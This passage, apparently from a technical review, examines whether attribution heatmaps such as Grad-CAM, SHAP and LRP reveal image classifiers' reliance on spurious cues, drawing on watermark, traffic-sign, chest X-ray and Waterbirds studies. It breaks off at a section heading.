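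Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it in a real audit. Developers first train a network that must use a known cue, then check that the method highlights it. Clark and colleagues' results suggest also training a network without the cue and checking that its heatmaps look different. For example, if the cue is a tag on an X-ray and both networks produce similar maps of the same tagged image, a highlighted tag can't confirm that a network relies on it. If the maps differ clearly, the method has passed the test for that kind of tag, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a blurred background.

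## Whether heatmaps change with how much a model relies on the cue

Comparing two networks' heatmaps for the same image is a stricter test than checking whether one network's heatmap highlights the cue. The cue's size, brightness and edges are the same for both networks, so any difference between the heatmaps must come from the networks. That difference matters more than the share of attribution the cue gets in either heatmap. Suppose only one network relies on a hospital tag. A method that gives the tag 60% of the attribution for both networks fails the test, while one that gives it 15% for the network that relies on it and 5% for the other passes.

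### The same pictures with different labels

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early version of this test. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appeared equally often in every kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene from the same pictures. Removing the object reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but did not lower the scene network's.

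Yang and Kim averaged each attribution method's scores over the object's pixels, then subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the heatmap methods, followed by SmoothGrad.

Their next experiment was closer to a search for spurious features. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, using pictures in which every bamboo forest contained a dog. For the first network, no other scene contained one, so the dog predicted the label. Each later network was trained with dogs in one more kind of scene, until the tenth had dogs in every kind and their presence no longer helped predict the label. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points for the first six networks and changed it by at most 2 points for the other four.

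Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed these drops in accuracy. The other heatmaps changed much less, and guided backpropagation hardly changed at all. Because the drops fall into two clusters, the result mainly shows that Grad-CAM can separate networks that rely on the dog from those that don't. It is weaker evidence that the scores rise in proportion to reliance.

Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a visible dog until adding it to a scene left the class scores nearly unchanged. Most methods still gave the dog's area much higher attribution scores in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Some of this attribution may be correct, since parts of the dog could raise a class score while other parts lower it by the same amount. Yang and Kim kept only the positive attribution scores, so these effects could not cancel out.

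### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published a more detailed experiment with a watermark. They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark at the top of the picture.
- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats have the watermark.
- **No watermark:** none of the pictures has it.

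They trained small convolutional networks on each dataset, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points for each split. The table shows each group's average AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

| Training data | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

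The confounded networks lost 0.13 AUROC on balanced data, which confirms that they relied on the watermark. They also used the animals, because a rule based only on the watermark would have lost 0.30, falling from 0.80 on the confounded test set to 0.50 on the balanced one. The networks lost less when no picture had a watermark, probably because AUROC depends only on how the pictures are ranked. The missing watermark affects all pictures similarly, but in the balanced test set half of the cats have watermarks, which moves them above dogs that have none.

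Clark and colleagues then took 1,440 test pictures and made a copy of each with the watermark and a copy without it. They computed heatmaps with five methods: integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of LRP (called ε and αβ), and deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation. Their measure is the relative importance on the watermark, or RIW:

RIW = average absolute score of the watermark's pixels / average absolute score of all pixels

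An RIW of 1 means that the watermark's pixels score no higher than the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means that it receives 24% of the attribution. The maximum is about 8.3, when the map highlights only the watermark.

If heatmaps mainly reflect what a network has learned about the label, the RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. The table shows the average RIW for dog pictures with the watermark. Results for cat pictures were similar.

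| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

With integrated gradients, the watermark's attribution share was about 22% for the confounded networks and 20% for the balanced ones, a difference few people would notice in a heatmap. The edge filter gave the watermark almost as high a score. Networks trained without watermarks produced the highest scores, so a high RIW is a poor sign of a learned shortcut.

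Clark and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in RIW that one factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. When only the confounded and balanced networks were included, it explained 61% to 70%, while the difference in training explained 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps depend far more on how visually prominent a feature is than on what the network has learned. They call for earlier successes, including the horse watermark, to be re-evaluated.

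### Why 2% understates the difference

The 2% to 3% comes from pooling pictures with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark changes the RIW so much that any other factor explains only a small part of the total variation. An auditor who wants to know why a visible watermark is highlighted would look only at pictures that contain it.

A rough calculation for those pictures, using the means and standard errors in the paper's supplement, shows that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and between 9% and 19% across the five methods. The same calculation on the pooled pictures reproduces the published figures for integrated gradients of 70% for the watermark's presence and 2% for training.

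Even 11% is too little for a reliable judgement from one map. If someone picked a watermarked picture at random for each kind of network, the confounded network would have the higher RIW only about 70% of the time. Clark and colleagues also averaged each picture's score over five networks, so a map from one network would probably be even less reliable.

Averages over many pictures are much more precise. With 100 pictures for each kind of network, the expected difference in average RIW would be about five times its standard error. Clark and colleagues found the difference statistically significant for every method, with p below 10⁻¹⁶. A dataset-wide average might therefore distinguish networks whose individual maps look the same.

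However, these tests treat the pictures as the independent observations and ignore differences between networks. Each kind of training had only five networks, all using the same split of the data. Two balanced networks with different starting points might also differ in their average RIW, and adding more pictures would not remove that difference. Testing whether the average can identify a reliant network would require computing it for many networks of each kind and checking how far the two groups overlap. Cardozo and colleagues used 100 networks of each kind, but they trained a classifier on the heatmaps instead of using a simple average.

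The result also depends on the reference model. An auditor who compared a confounded network with one trained without watermarks would find a lower RIW for the confounded network, and might wrongly conclude that it does not rely on the watermark. The confounded network has the higher RIW only if the reference model was trained on data in which the watermark was equally common in both classes.

### What the watermark did to the output

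Clark and colleagues grouped the networks by their training data and did not measure how much the watermark changed each prediction. This omission matters most for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on pictures without watermarks to 0.87 on balanced pictures and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark still affected their output. The lower score on confounded pictures, where most of the watermarks are on dogs, suggests the watermark tended to push these networks towards "cat".

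These networks had not learned a shortcut, but a heatmap isn't necessarily wrong if it highlights something that changes the output. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is easier to interpret because the balanced networks did equally well with and without watermarks, though they may still use the watermark as a suppressor variable.

Clark and colleagues had a copy of every picture without the watermark, so they could have calculated the drop in class score, Δ, for each picture and network and checked whether a higher RIW went with a larger drop. Their experiment shows that heatmaps barely distinguish two kinds of training, but without this comparison it doesn't show how well heatmaps match the watermark's effect on individual predictions.

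The shortcut was also only moderately strong. The confounded networks still used the animals, so their maps should differ less from those of the balanced networks than if the confounded networks had used only the watermark. This may partly explain the small difference in RIW.

### Absolute scores and untested methods

The RIW ignores whether a pixel raises or lowers the class score. Suppose a watermark has four pixels, and a confounded network's heatmap gives them +2, +2, +1 and +1 for "dog". A balanced network, which has learned to correct for the watermark, gives them +2, −2, +1 and −1. The absolute scores add up to 6 in both cases, but the signed scores add up to 6 for the confounded network and 0 for the balanced one. The difference may be less clear in real heatmaps, but a signed measure could detect it where the RIW cannot. Many published heatmaps also show absolute scores, so the finding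 applies directly to them.

All five methods send gradients or relevance backwards through the network. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, which did best in Yang and Kim's comparison, or any method that covers parts of the image and records the change in output, such as occlusion or LIME. Covering methods are closer to a removal test and may respond more to how much the model relies on the cue. The experiment also used only one small type of network and the default settings for most methods. No one appears to have published a reply by early December 2026.

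*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports a more favourable result for Grad-CAM. In its example, a network learned to recognise cars by a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the top-left corner. On pictures with the square, the highest-scoring point fell inside the square in 96% of gradient maps and all Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without it, the highest-scoring point still fell in the same corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook says these maps differ from those of a network trained without the square.

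Highlighting the empty corner can be correct, because the missing square is evidence that the picture does not show a car. The result also shows that a heatmap can sometimes reveal a cue absent from the test image, at least if the cue always appeared in the same place. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the watermark also had a fixed place in the training pictures, but that area hardly stood out when it was empty. With integrated gradients, its RIW was 1.11 for the confounded networks and 1.04 for the balanced ones.

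### Inverted colours

A watermark that brightens a picture also raises its pixels' numerical values. To separate brightness from edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted colour code, in which 0 is the brightest value and 1 the darkest. Inverting the code doesn't change the information in the pictures or the edge filter's output, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones.

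For the confounded and balanced networks, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more, so the two variants of LRP led to opposite conclusions about the same networks and pictures.

The baseline probably explains much of this reversal. In integrated gradients, a pixel's score grows with its distance from the baseline, here zero. Under the usual colour code, a bright pixel might have a value of 0.9. The inversion changes that value to 0.1, so the same average gradient would give the pixel a ninth of the score. The inversion also changes the zero baseline from a black picture to a white one.

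The reversal shows that an arbitrary choice of colour code can determine whether a watermark stands out. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a highlighted watermark as evidence of a shortcut, but the reversal does not prove that the maps ignore the network.

### Lightness as a cue

Clark and colleagues also tested a cue that covers the whole picture. They used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, stored as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded dataset, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced dataset, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. A third dataset had neither change.

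The networks relied on lightness much more than the earlier ones had relied on the watermark. The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks stayed at about 0.89 on both.

Lightness has no particular location, so Clark and colleagues compared channels instead of regions. They divided the total absolute score of the lightness channel by the average total of the three channels. For every method except deconvolution, this ratio was mostly higher for brightened pictures and lower for darkened ones, whichever dataset the network had learned from. Dark and bright pictures were equally common in training, so a method that measured what the network had learned should not have given the bright ones higher ratios so consistently.

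Deconvolution came closer to what an auditor would want. With the balanced networks and those trained on unaltered lightness, its ratio did not noticeably depend on how light the picture was. With the confounded networks, the ratio was slightly but significantly higher for both darkened and brightened pictures than for normal ones. According to the paper's discussion, the ratios for dark, normal and bright pictures also differed more for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ, although according to a figure caption there were no notable changes between the three kinds of training. Clark and colleagues accept that what a network has learned can contribute to its heatmaps, even if the picture itself has more influence.

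### Traffic signs and their surroundings

In both of Clark and colleagues' experiments, the cue was an artificial change to the picture. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) studied a more natural cue, the surroundings of a traffic sign. The researchers made six sets of computer-generated pictures of 82 German signs, with 500 training and 600 test pictures per sign. In three of the sets, each sign appears where drivers would expect it, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings are random. Within each group of three, the camera always faces the sign in one set, and its angle varies by a medium amount in another and by a large amount in the third.

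Their measure, the pixel ratio, is the share of the attribution that falls on the sign. The paper describes it in two ways:

ratio 1 = positive scores on the sign / absolute scores in the whole image

ratio 2 = positive scores on the sign / positive scores in the whole image

The two ratios differ whenever a map contains negative scores. If the positive scores are 6 on the sign and 2 on the background, and the negative scores sum to −2, the first ratio is 6/10 = 0.60 and the second is 6/8 = 0.75. The second is relevance mass accuracy. It is unclear which ratio the published figures use, so other researchers can't safely compare their own results with them.

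Sielemann and colleagues computed heatmaps for 16,400 test pictures with frontal views and typical surroundings. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that switches regions of the picture on and off. The table shows the average pixel ratios for networks that were also trained on frontal views. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network than ResNet.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, typical surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, typical surroundings |
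|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Kernel SHAP attributed slightly more of all three networks' predictions to the background when the surroundings had been informative in training. For ConvNeXt-Small, the pixel ratio fell from 0.659 to 0.633. Grad-CAM showed the opposite for the same network, so someone using only Grad-CAM would have concluded that training with informative surroundings made the network focus more on the sign. Across all three camera settings, the expected increase in background attribution appeared in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The amount of camera variation had no clear effect.

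The confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM. By these intervals, the reversed order for ConvNeXt-Small is also statistically significant. But the intervals describe variation between pictures. Each pixel ratio comes from a single trained network, so this experiment, like the watermark experiment, doesn't measure how much retraining the same kind of network would change the average.

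### Other influences on the pixel ratio

The type of network had a larger effect than the training data. With Kernel SHAP and random surroundings, the ratio was 0.083 higher for ResNet-50 than for ConvNeXt-Small, about three times the effect of informative surroundings on ConvNeXt-Small.

The shape of the sign mattered even more. For the ConvNeXt-Small network trained with random surroundings, the average pixel ratio was 0.738 for rectangular signs, 0.669 for circular ones and 0.624 for triangular ones. Geometry may explain part of this, because a triangle fills only half of the rectangle around it and a circle fills about 79%, so even a map with evenly spread scores would give a triangular sign a lower ratio. Sielemann and colleagues found the same order with finer heatmaps, but unlike the RIW, which corrects for the watermark's area, the pixel ratio doesn't correct for the sign's area.

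In another experiment, Sielemann and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the test pictures the same and training new networks on signs of only one shape. For triangular signs, ConvNeXt-Small's ratio rose from 0.583 to 0.657. A network that has to distinguish triangles from circles can use the boundary between the sign and the background, but that boundary helps less when every sign is a triangle. Some attribution to the background may therefore come from recognising the sign's outline, which is a legitimate feature.

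These results rule out a universal threshold for acceptable attention to the background. If a developer required a pixel ratio of at least 0.7 with Kernel SHAP, every ResNet-50 would pass and every ConvNeXt would fail, whatever surroundings they had trained with. With a threshold of 0.65, the ConvNeXt-Small trained on frontal views with random surroundings would pass and the one trained with typical surroundings would fail, but every ConvNeXt-Tiny would fail too. Pixel ratios are informative only when compared between similar networks, using the same test pictures and attribution method.

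### Very small differences in accuracy

The accuracy of the traffic-sign networks barely depended on the surroundings. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on frontal views with typical surroundings, scored 99.89% on test pictures with typical surroundings and 99.80% on those with random ones. The difference of 0.09 percentage points is about 44 of the 49,200 test pictures. The network trained with random surroundings also scored 0.05 points higher with typical surroundings than with random ones, so only about 0.04 points, or 20 pictures, can be attributed to what the first network had learned about surroundings.

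The signs are so easy to recognise that the networks can usually classify them without the background, so the small change in the heatmaps is not a failure to detect strong reliance. Comparing the class scores with and without the usual surroundings would have been more sensitive.

Sielemann and colleagues found that networks trained with typical surroundings were consistently more accurate on test pictures with typical surroundings, but only by a tiny amount. They conclude that whether attention to the background is harmful depends on where the developer plans to use the network. For example, a wildlife sign is more likely on a country road. That link may be useful to a car that drives on German roads, but it could become a weakness if the car encountered a misplaced sign.

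### Increasing the cue's strength in steps

Comparing two kinds of network can show that heatmaps respond to reliance on a cue, but a series of networks with different degrees of reliance is needed to show whether heatmaps track the amount. In Hinns and Martens' experiment with watermarked zebras, the watermark's average rank among parts of the picture improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5 after the share of watermarked zebras passed 25%. Over the same range, the accuracy gap between pictures with and without watermarks grew steeply. A rank can't go above first place, so it stops reflecting further increases in reliance once the watermark is near the top. This made the rank more useful for detecting reliance early than for measuring how strong it was.

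Positive and negative values within a part could cancel out in Hinns and Martens' averages. This may be one reason why their maps changed clearly with training while the RIW hardly changed, though they also used a different measure and a watermark that appeared only on zebras. The highlighted area in OSCAR's maps of CelebA faces also moved from the lower face towards the hair as Achara and colleagues weakened the link between gender and hair colour.

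Hinns and Martens also compared two networks that recognised actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. The first learned from pictures in which each action had its usual setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. The second also learned from some pictures with other settings. Its heatmaps assigned more importance to the person for all three actions, and generally less to rocks and water. The second network was also trained with random cropping and flipping, so the change in settings may not account for the whole difference.

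Some researchers score named features instead of pixels. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained ten networks on skin-lesion images with an artificial microscope border at rates from 0% to 90%, and calculated how much of each network's accuracy was due to the border. It also scored a timestamp that was absent from the training images but often appeared with the border in the test images. This is a useful check for false alarms, because a method could credit an unused feature for accompanying one that the network uses.

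Tokas and colleagues ran a similar series in October 2026 to test *Hide and Seek*, their method of hiding a named feature and recording the fall in class probability. They added a coloured block to the training pictures, with a different colour for each class, and raised the share of pictures with a block from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. That makes 11 networks for each dataset. One sentence in the paper mentions only four rates, but the reported p-values match 11. They measured reliance on the block with an accuracy gap:

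gap = accuracy on pictures without blocks − accuracy on pictures with blocks at the training rate

The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the network comes to rely on the block. Tokas and colleagues scored 26 real features of faces in CelebA and 103 features of everyday scenes in COCO-Stuff, but not the block itself, and averaged the absolute scores for each network. If the block replaces these features, their average score should fall along with the gap, giving a positive correlation.

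*Hide and Seek* was compared with two other methods, TCAV and PCBM. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a direction in the network's activations that represents a feature. PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the network and uses that model's weights as scores. The three versions of PCBM use different networks to recognise the features.

| Method | Correlation on CelebA | Correlation on COCO-Stuff |
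|---|---|---|
| *Hide and Seek* | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

*Hide and Seek* was the only method with a strong positive correlation on both datasets. It is a removal test, so this result shows that two numerical measures agree. It doesn't show that heatmaps change with how much a model relies on the cue, because none of the methods in the table produced a heatmap for this test.

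The averages also don't show what has replaced the real features. A network that had learned little about faces for some other reason could score just as low.

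## Heatmaps compared with numbers on confounded test sets

Some studies report both a heatmap and a measure of reliance for the same model. The two can agree or conflict, or the spurious cue may have no specific location in the image for a heatmap to mark. Most of these studies measured reliance for some purpose other than comparing it with heatmaps, so readers have to work out what the comparison shows.

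### Chest X-rays with the lungs removed

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks to detect five conditions and tested them on images with the lungs masked out and on images showing only the lungs. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better without the lungs than with the lungs alone. On the lungs alone, they performed near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

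Some legitimate evidence of disease lies outside the lungs. An enlarged heart remains visible when a mask removes only the lungs, and fluid can collect just beyond the mask's edge. Performance rose considerably when Sourget and colleagues kept a rectangle around the lungs instead of the lungs' exact outline. The lungs-only images also have far more black area than any training image, which may partly explain the poor results.

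Sourget and colleagues also trained new networks on X-rays from which they had removed the whole rectangle around the lungs. These networks reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, while a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. The new networks' performance shows that the rest of the image predicts the diagnosis, but not how much the original networks rely on it.

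Sourget and colleagues used SHAP for their heatmaps because it had done well in Sun and colleagues' experiments with planted tags. In one X-ray, the heatmap for an enlarged heart highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. This agrees with the masking results, which show only that useful information lies outside the lungs, and it points to a possible source of that information. Erasing pacemakers from the images would test whether the classifier relies on them.

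Other maps were less helpful. On X-rays without lungs, SHAP sometimes highlighted the edge of the image, far from the heart, for no reason apparent to Sourget and colleagues. They add that a map of a single image may miss a cue that affects the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. In such cases the heatmap can't identify the cause of a problem that the numerical measure indicates.

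### Right region, wrong feature

Sourget and colleagues repeated the masking test with networks that had to detect glaucoma in Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially at how much of the disc is taken up by the cup, a hollow in its center. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

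The masking test gave no sign here that the networks relied on spurious features. Networks trained and tested on full images had an AUROC of 0.68, and those given only the disc reached 0.78. AUROC fell to 0.58 without the disc and to 0.44, no better than guessing, without the rectangle around it. The SHAP map of an eye with glaucoma also highlighted the disc, but it highlighted the borders of the photograph too, where the three cameras in the dataset leave different traces.

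Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the mask around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The AUROC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested. The networks used the right region but may have relied on the wrong feature, the disc's size.

An invented example shows why neither a heatmap nor a masking test can detect this. One classifier reports glaucoma when the cup is more than half as wide as the disc, and another reports it when the disc is more than 2 mm wide.

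| Eye (invented) | Disc width | Cup width | Ratio | Ratio classifier | Size classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 mm | 0.90 mm | 0.6 | Glaucoma | Healthy |
| B | 2.2 mm | 0.88 mm | 0.4 | Healthy | Glaucoma |

The classifiers give different predictions for each eye, yet both depend entirely on the disc. A heatmap could give the disc 100% of the attribution in each case, and covering the disc would reduce both classifiers to chance accuracy. Telling them apart requires changing the disc's width while keeping the ratio fixed.

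The enlarged masks only approximate that change. They also expose a ring of retina around the disc, which the networks could have detected instead. Healthy and diseased discs both vary in size, so slightly enlarging one group should still leave some overlap. The perfect score therefore suggests that the networks used more than size. Sourget and colleagues also ran this test on the networks trained with masked images. Full photographs have no sharp black border around the disc, so a network trained on them may judge disc size less easily. The experiment is good evidence that a heatmap can highlight the correct location while the network uses a wrong feature there, but weaker evidence that this happens with an ordinary glaucoma network.

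### Adding a disease to a healthy X-ray

Masking destroys part of the image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead used an image generator to add a disease to a healthy chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic and found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases for the six conditions used in the main test.

Cooke and colleagues ran four published chest X-ray models on each image before and after the edit. They converted each predicted probability to a percentile among that model's predictions for the whole dataset and recorded the median change in percentile. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its prediction for the added disease but not its predictions for unrelated ones. All four models also raised their predictions for other diseases. ElixrB's predictions for pneumonia and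 fluid in the lungs (edema) rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts, but an added lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

These figures probably overstate the effect. An edit often added more than one disease, and radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images meant to show something else (and in 92% of those meant to show edema), so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart is partly correct. Percentiles can also magnify small changes. If a model gives nearly every patient a very low probability of a hernia, a rise from 0.5% to 1% could move an image past half of the dataset. Neither point explains why edema should raise the prediction for a hernia, which is medically unrelated.

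Cooke and colleagues used heatmaps to check whether the added disease had caused the changes. For each combination of added and predicted disease, they took the ten image pairs whose predictions had changed most and the ten whose had changed least. They averaged the differences between the heatmaps before and after the edit, which gave 36 maps. For a model trained only on data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the maps highlighted the added disease instead of the area where the predicted one would normally appear.

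This agrees with the numbers, but it is weak evidence that heatmaps can detect shortcuts, because the numbers were used to choose which images to examine. The edit also changes the picture most where the new disease appears, and Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment found that heatmaps tend to highlight a conspicuous addition whether or not the model has learned to rely on it. The pairs with the smallest changes in prediction could have served as a control. If their heatmaps had shifted just as much, the shift would not have reflected the effect on the output. But there is only one average heatmap for each combination, which apparently covers both sets of pairs, so the two sets can't be compared. The NIH model also showed less sign of shortcuts on the numerical measures than a version trained on several datasets.

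Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real and edited images. It largely stopped raising its predictions for unrelated diseases, and its AUROC for edema on NIH images was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for the earlier NIH model. But each edited training image was meant to show just one disease, and the new model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. This reversal changes the sign of the measured effect on the prediction, but a heatmap of absolute scores might highlight the second disease in both models without showing that its effect had reversed.

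### Grad-CAM pictures beside worst-group accuracy

Papers that propose ways to reduce reliance on spurious features often print a few Grad-CAM maps next to a table of worst-group accuracy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. It introduces SCER, a method that penalises a classifier when its weights align with the differences between backgrounds within a class. The paper compares SCER on Waterbirds with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group.

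| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | What the Grad-CAM maps highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1% | 69.1% | The whole picture, with much of the background |
| Group DRO | 88.8% | 78.6% | Some parts of the bird |
| SCER | 92.1% | 91.2% | The bird's body, head, wings and tail |

The maps and the numbers put the three methods in the same order. But Park and colleagues treat a map that covers more of the bird as better, even though a classifier could identify a duck from its bill alone without using any water. So the difference between the second and third rows of maps may have little to do with reliance on the background.

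A handful of maps is also too small a sample to compare networks reliably. Suppose the map highlights the bird in 70% of pictures for an ordinary network and in 90% for an improved one. With five pictures chosen at random, all five maps will highlight the bird 17% of the time for the ordinary network (0.7⁵) and 59% for the improved one (0.9⁵). Authors who choose the pictures themselves can exaggerate or hide the difference, even unintentionally.

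In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) avoid that last problem by picking their pictures at random. Their classifier has an "easy" and a "hard" output for each class. After a first round of training, images the network classified correctly go to the easy output and the rest go to the hard one. Since a network that relies on the background gets the exceptions wrong, the hard outputs mostly collect them. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output received 82.2% of the landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

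Garg and colleagues show five Grad-CAM maps per output. On Waterbirds, the maps highlight the water for the easy waterbird output and the bird for the hard waterbird output. On CelebA, the maps for blond hair highlight the lower face for the easy output and the hair for the hard output. These patterns are consistent with the numerical results, but the two outputs are shown on different pictures, so the difference could come from the pictures as well as from the classifier. Computing both outputs' maps for the same picture would separate these two effects.

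This problem is worse for ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The heatmaps for the easy benign output highlight the patch, and those for the hard benign output highlight the lesion. But 99.7% of the benign images with patches went to the easy output, so almost none of the images in the hard group could have contained a patch to highlight.

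On ISIC, the scores also changed much less than the maps suggest. Garg and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.959 on all images and 0.924 on images without patches, compared with 0.957 and 0.922 for ordinary training. These scores give no sign of an improvement, though someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the new classifier had learned to ignore the patch. The maps of the easy output suggest that the classifier still uses the patch whenever there is one.

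### Cues left out of the figures

Garg and colleagues also tested their classifier on two sets of handwritten digits. In one, the digit's colour matched its class in 99.5% of training images. In the other, the digit 8 was rare within its class. They left both sets out of the Grad-CAM figure, explaining that such cues are global properties with no particular location, so attribution maps can't meaningfully highlight them.

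On the coloured digits, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% and an average accuracy of 20.1%, about what guessing among five classes would achieve. This is the paper's clearest case of reliance on a cue, and the one where a heatmap would be least useful. The planted blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments posed a similar problem. It is reasonable to leave such datasets out of a figure, but as a result, published comparisons of heatmaps and numbers mostly cover cues that a heatmap can show.

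Some of their results also support heatmaps better than the printed examples do. ExMap, an earlier method, clusters a trained network's heatmaps, treats the clusters as groups, and retrains the classifier to do well on all of them. Garg and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. GEORGE, which clusters the network's internal features instead, reached 76.2% and 53.7%. The methods differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a large set of heatmaps contains usable information about which images depend on the cue. The evidence that the clusters were useful still came from a numerical measure, worst-group accuracy.

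### Only the bird or only the background

A more direct way to check a map of a bird is to give the classifier only the bird. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, did this with a classifier that cuts each image into regions. Other pretrained models first outline parts of the picture that match named concepts. The classifier gives each region i a score g for class y and a weight α, and adds them up:

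class score = Σᵢ αᵢ,ᵧ · gᵢ,ᵧ

Its heatmap colours each region according to its contribution to this sum, so the map comes from the same calculation as the prediction.

Eisenberg and colleagues made two versions of each of 1,000 Waterbirds test images. One kept only the pixels inside the outlined regions (the foreground), and the other kept only the pixels outside them (the background). They filled the removed areas with the image's average colour and did not retrain the classifier. The paper numbers the four groups, and the table assumes that the numbers follow the benchmark's usual order.

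| Input | Average | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regions | 84.7% | 97.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% | 98.2% |
| Foreground only | 84.1% | 88.7% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 90.6% | 30.3% | 34.5% | 97.3% |

With the foreground alone, average accuracy barely changed and worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. With the background alone, average accuracy fell to 61.3% and worst-group accuracy to 30.3%. The classifier therefore appears to need the bird but not the background.

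The group scores are less reassuring because they show that the classifier followed the background most of the time. On background-only images, it scored over 90% where the background matched the label and about 30% to 35% where it did not. The low average hides this. Half of the test images have a misleading background, so a rule that used only the background would score 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, which averages to 50%. The average would therefore be low whether a classifier relied on the background or ignored it.

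It is also unclear how much background the foreground version removes. As Eisenberg and colleagues describe the method, the classifier normally receives only the outlined regions, one at a time. The foreground image joins the same pixels into a single picture, so the higher worst-group accuracy may come partly from the new format. The background image contains pixels that the classifier normally never receives, so the results on it show what the network has learned to associate with water and land, not what it uses in normal operation. Eisenberg and colleagues call the test a diagnostic instead of a benchmark because the foreground comes from the classifier's own regions.

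Even with these problems, the test is more informative than five heatmaps because it covers 1,000 images and its group scores show where the simple reading fails. A version with human-drawn outlines and a classifier that takes the whole image would be a good reference for judging Grad-CAM maps of Waterbirds.

### Setting artifacts against the diagnosis

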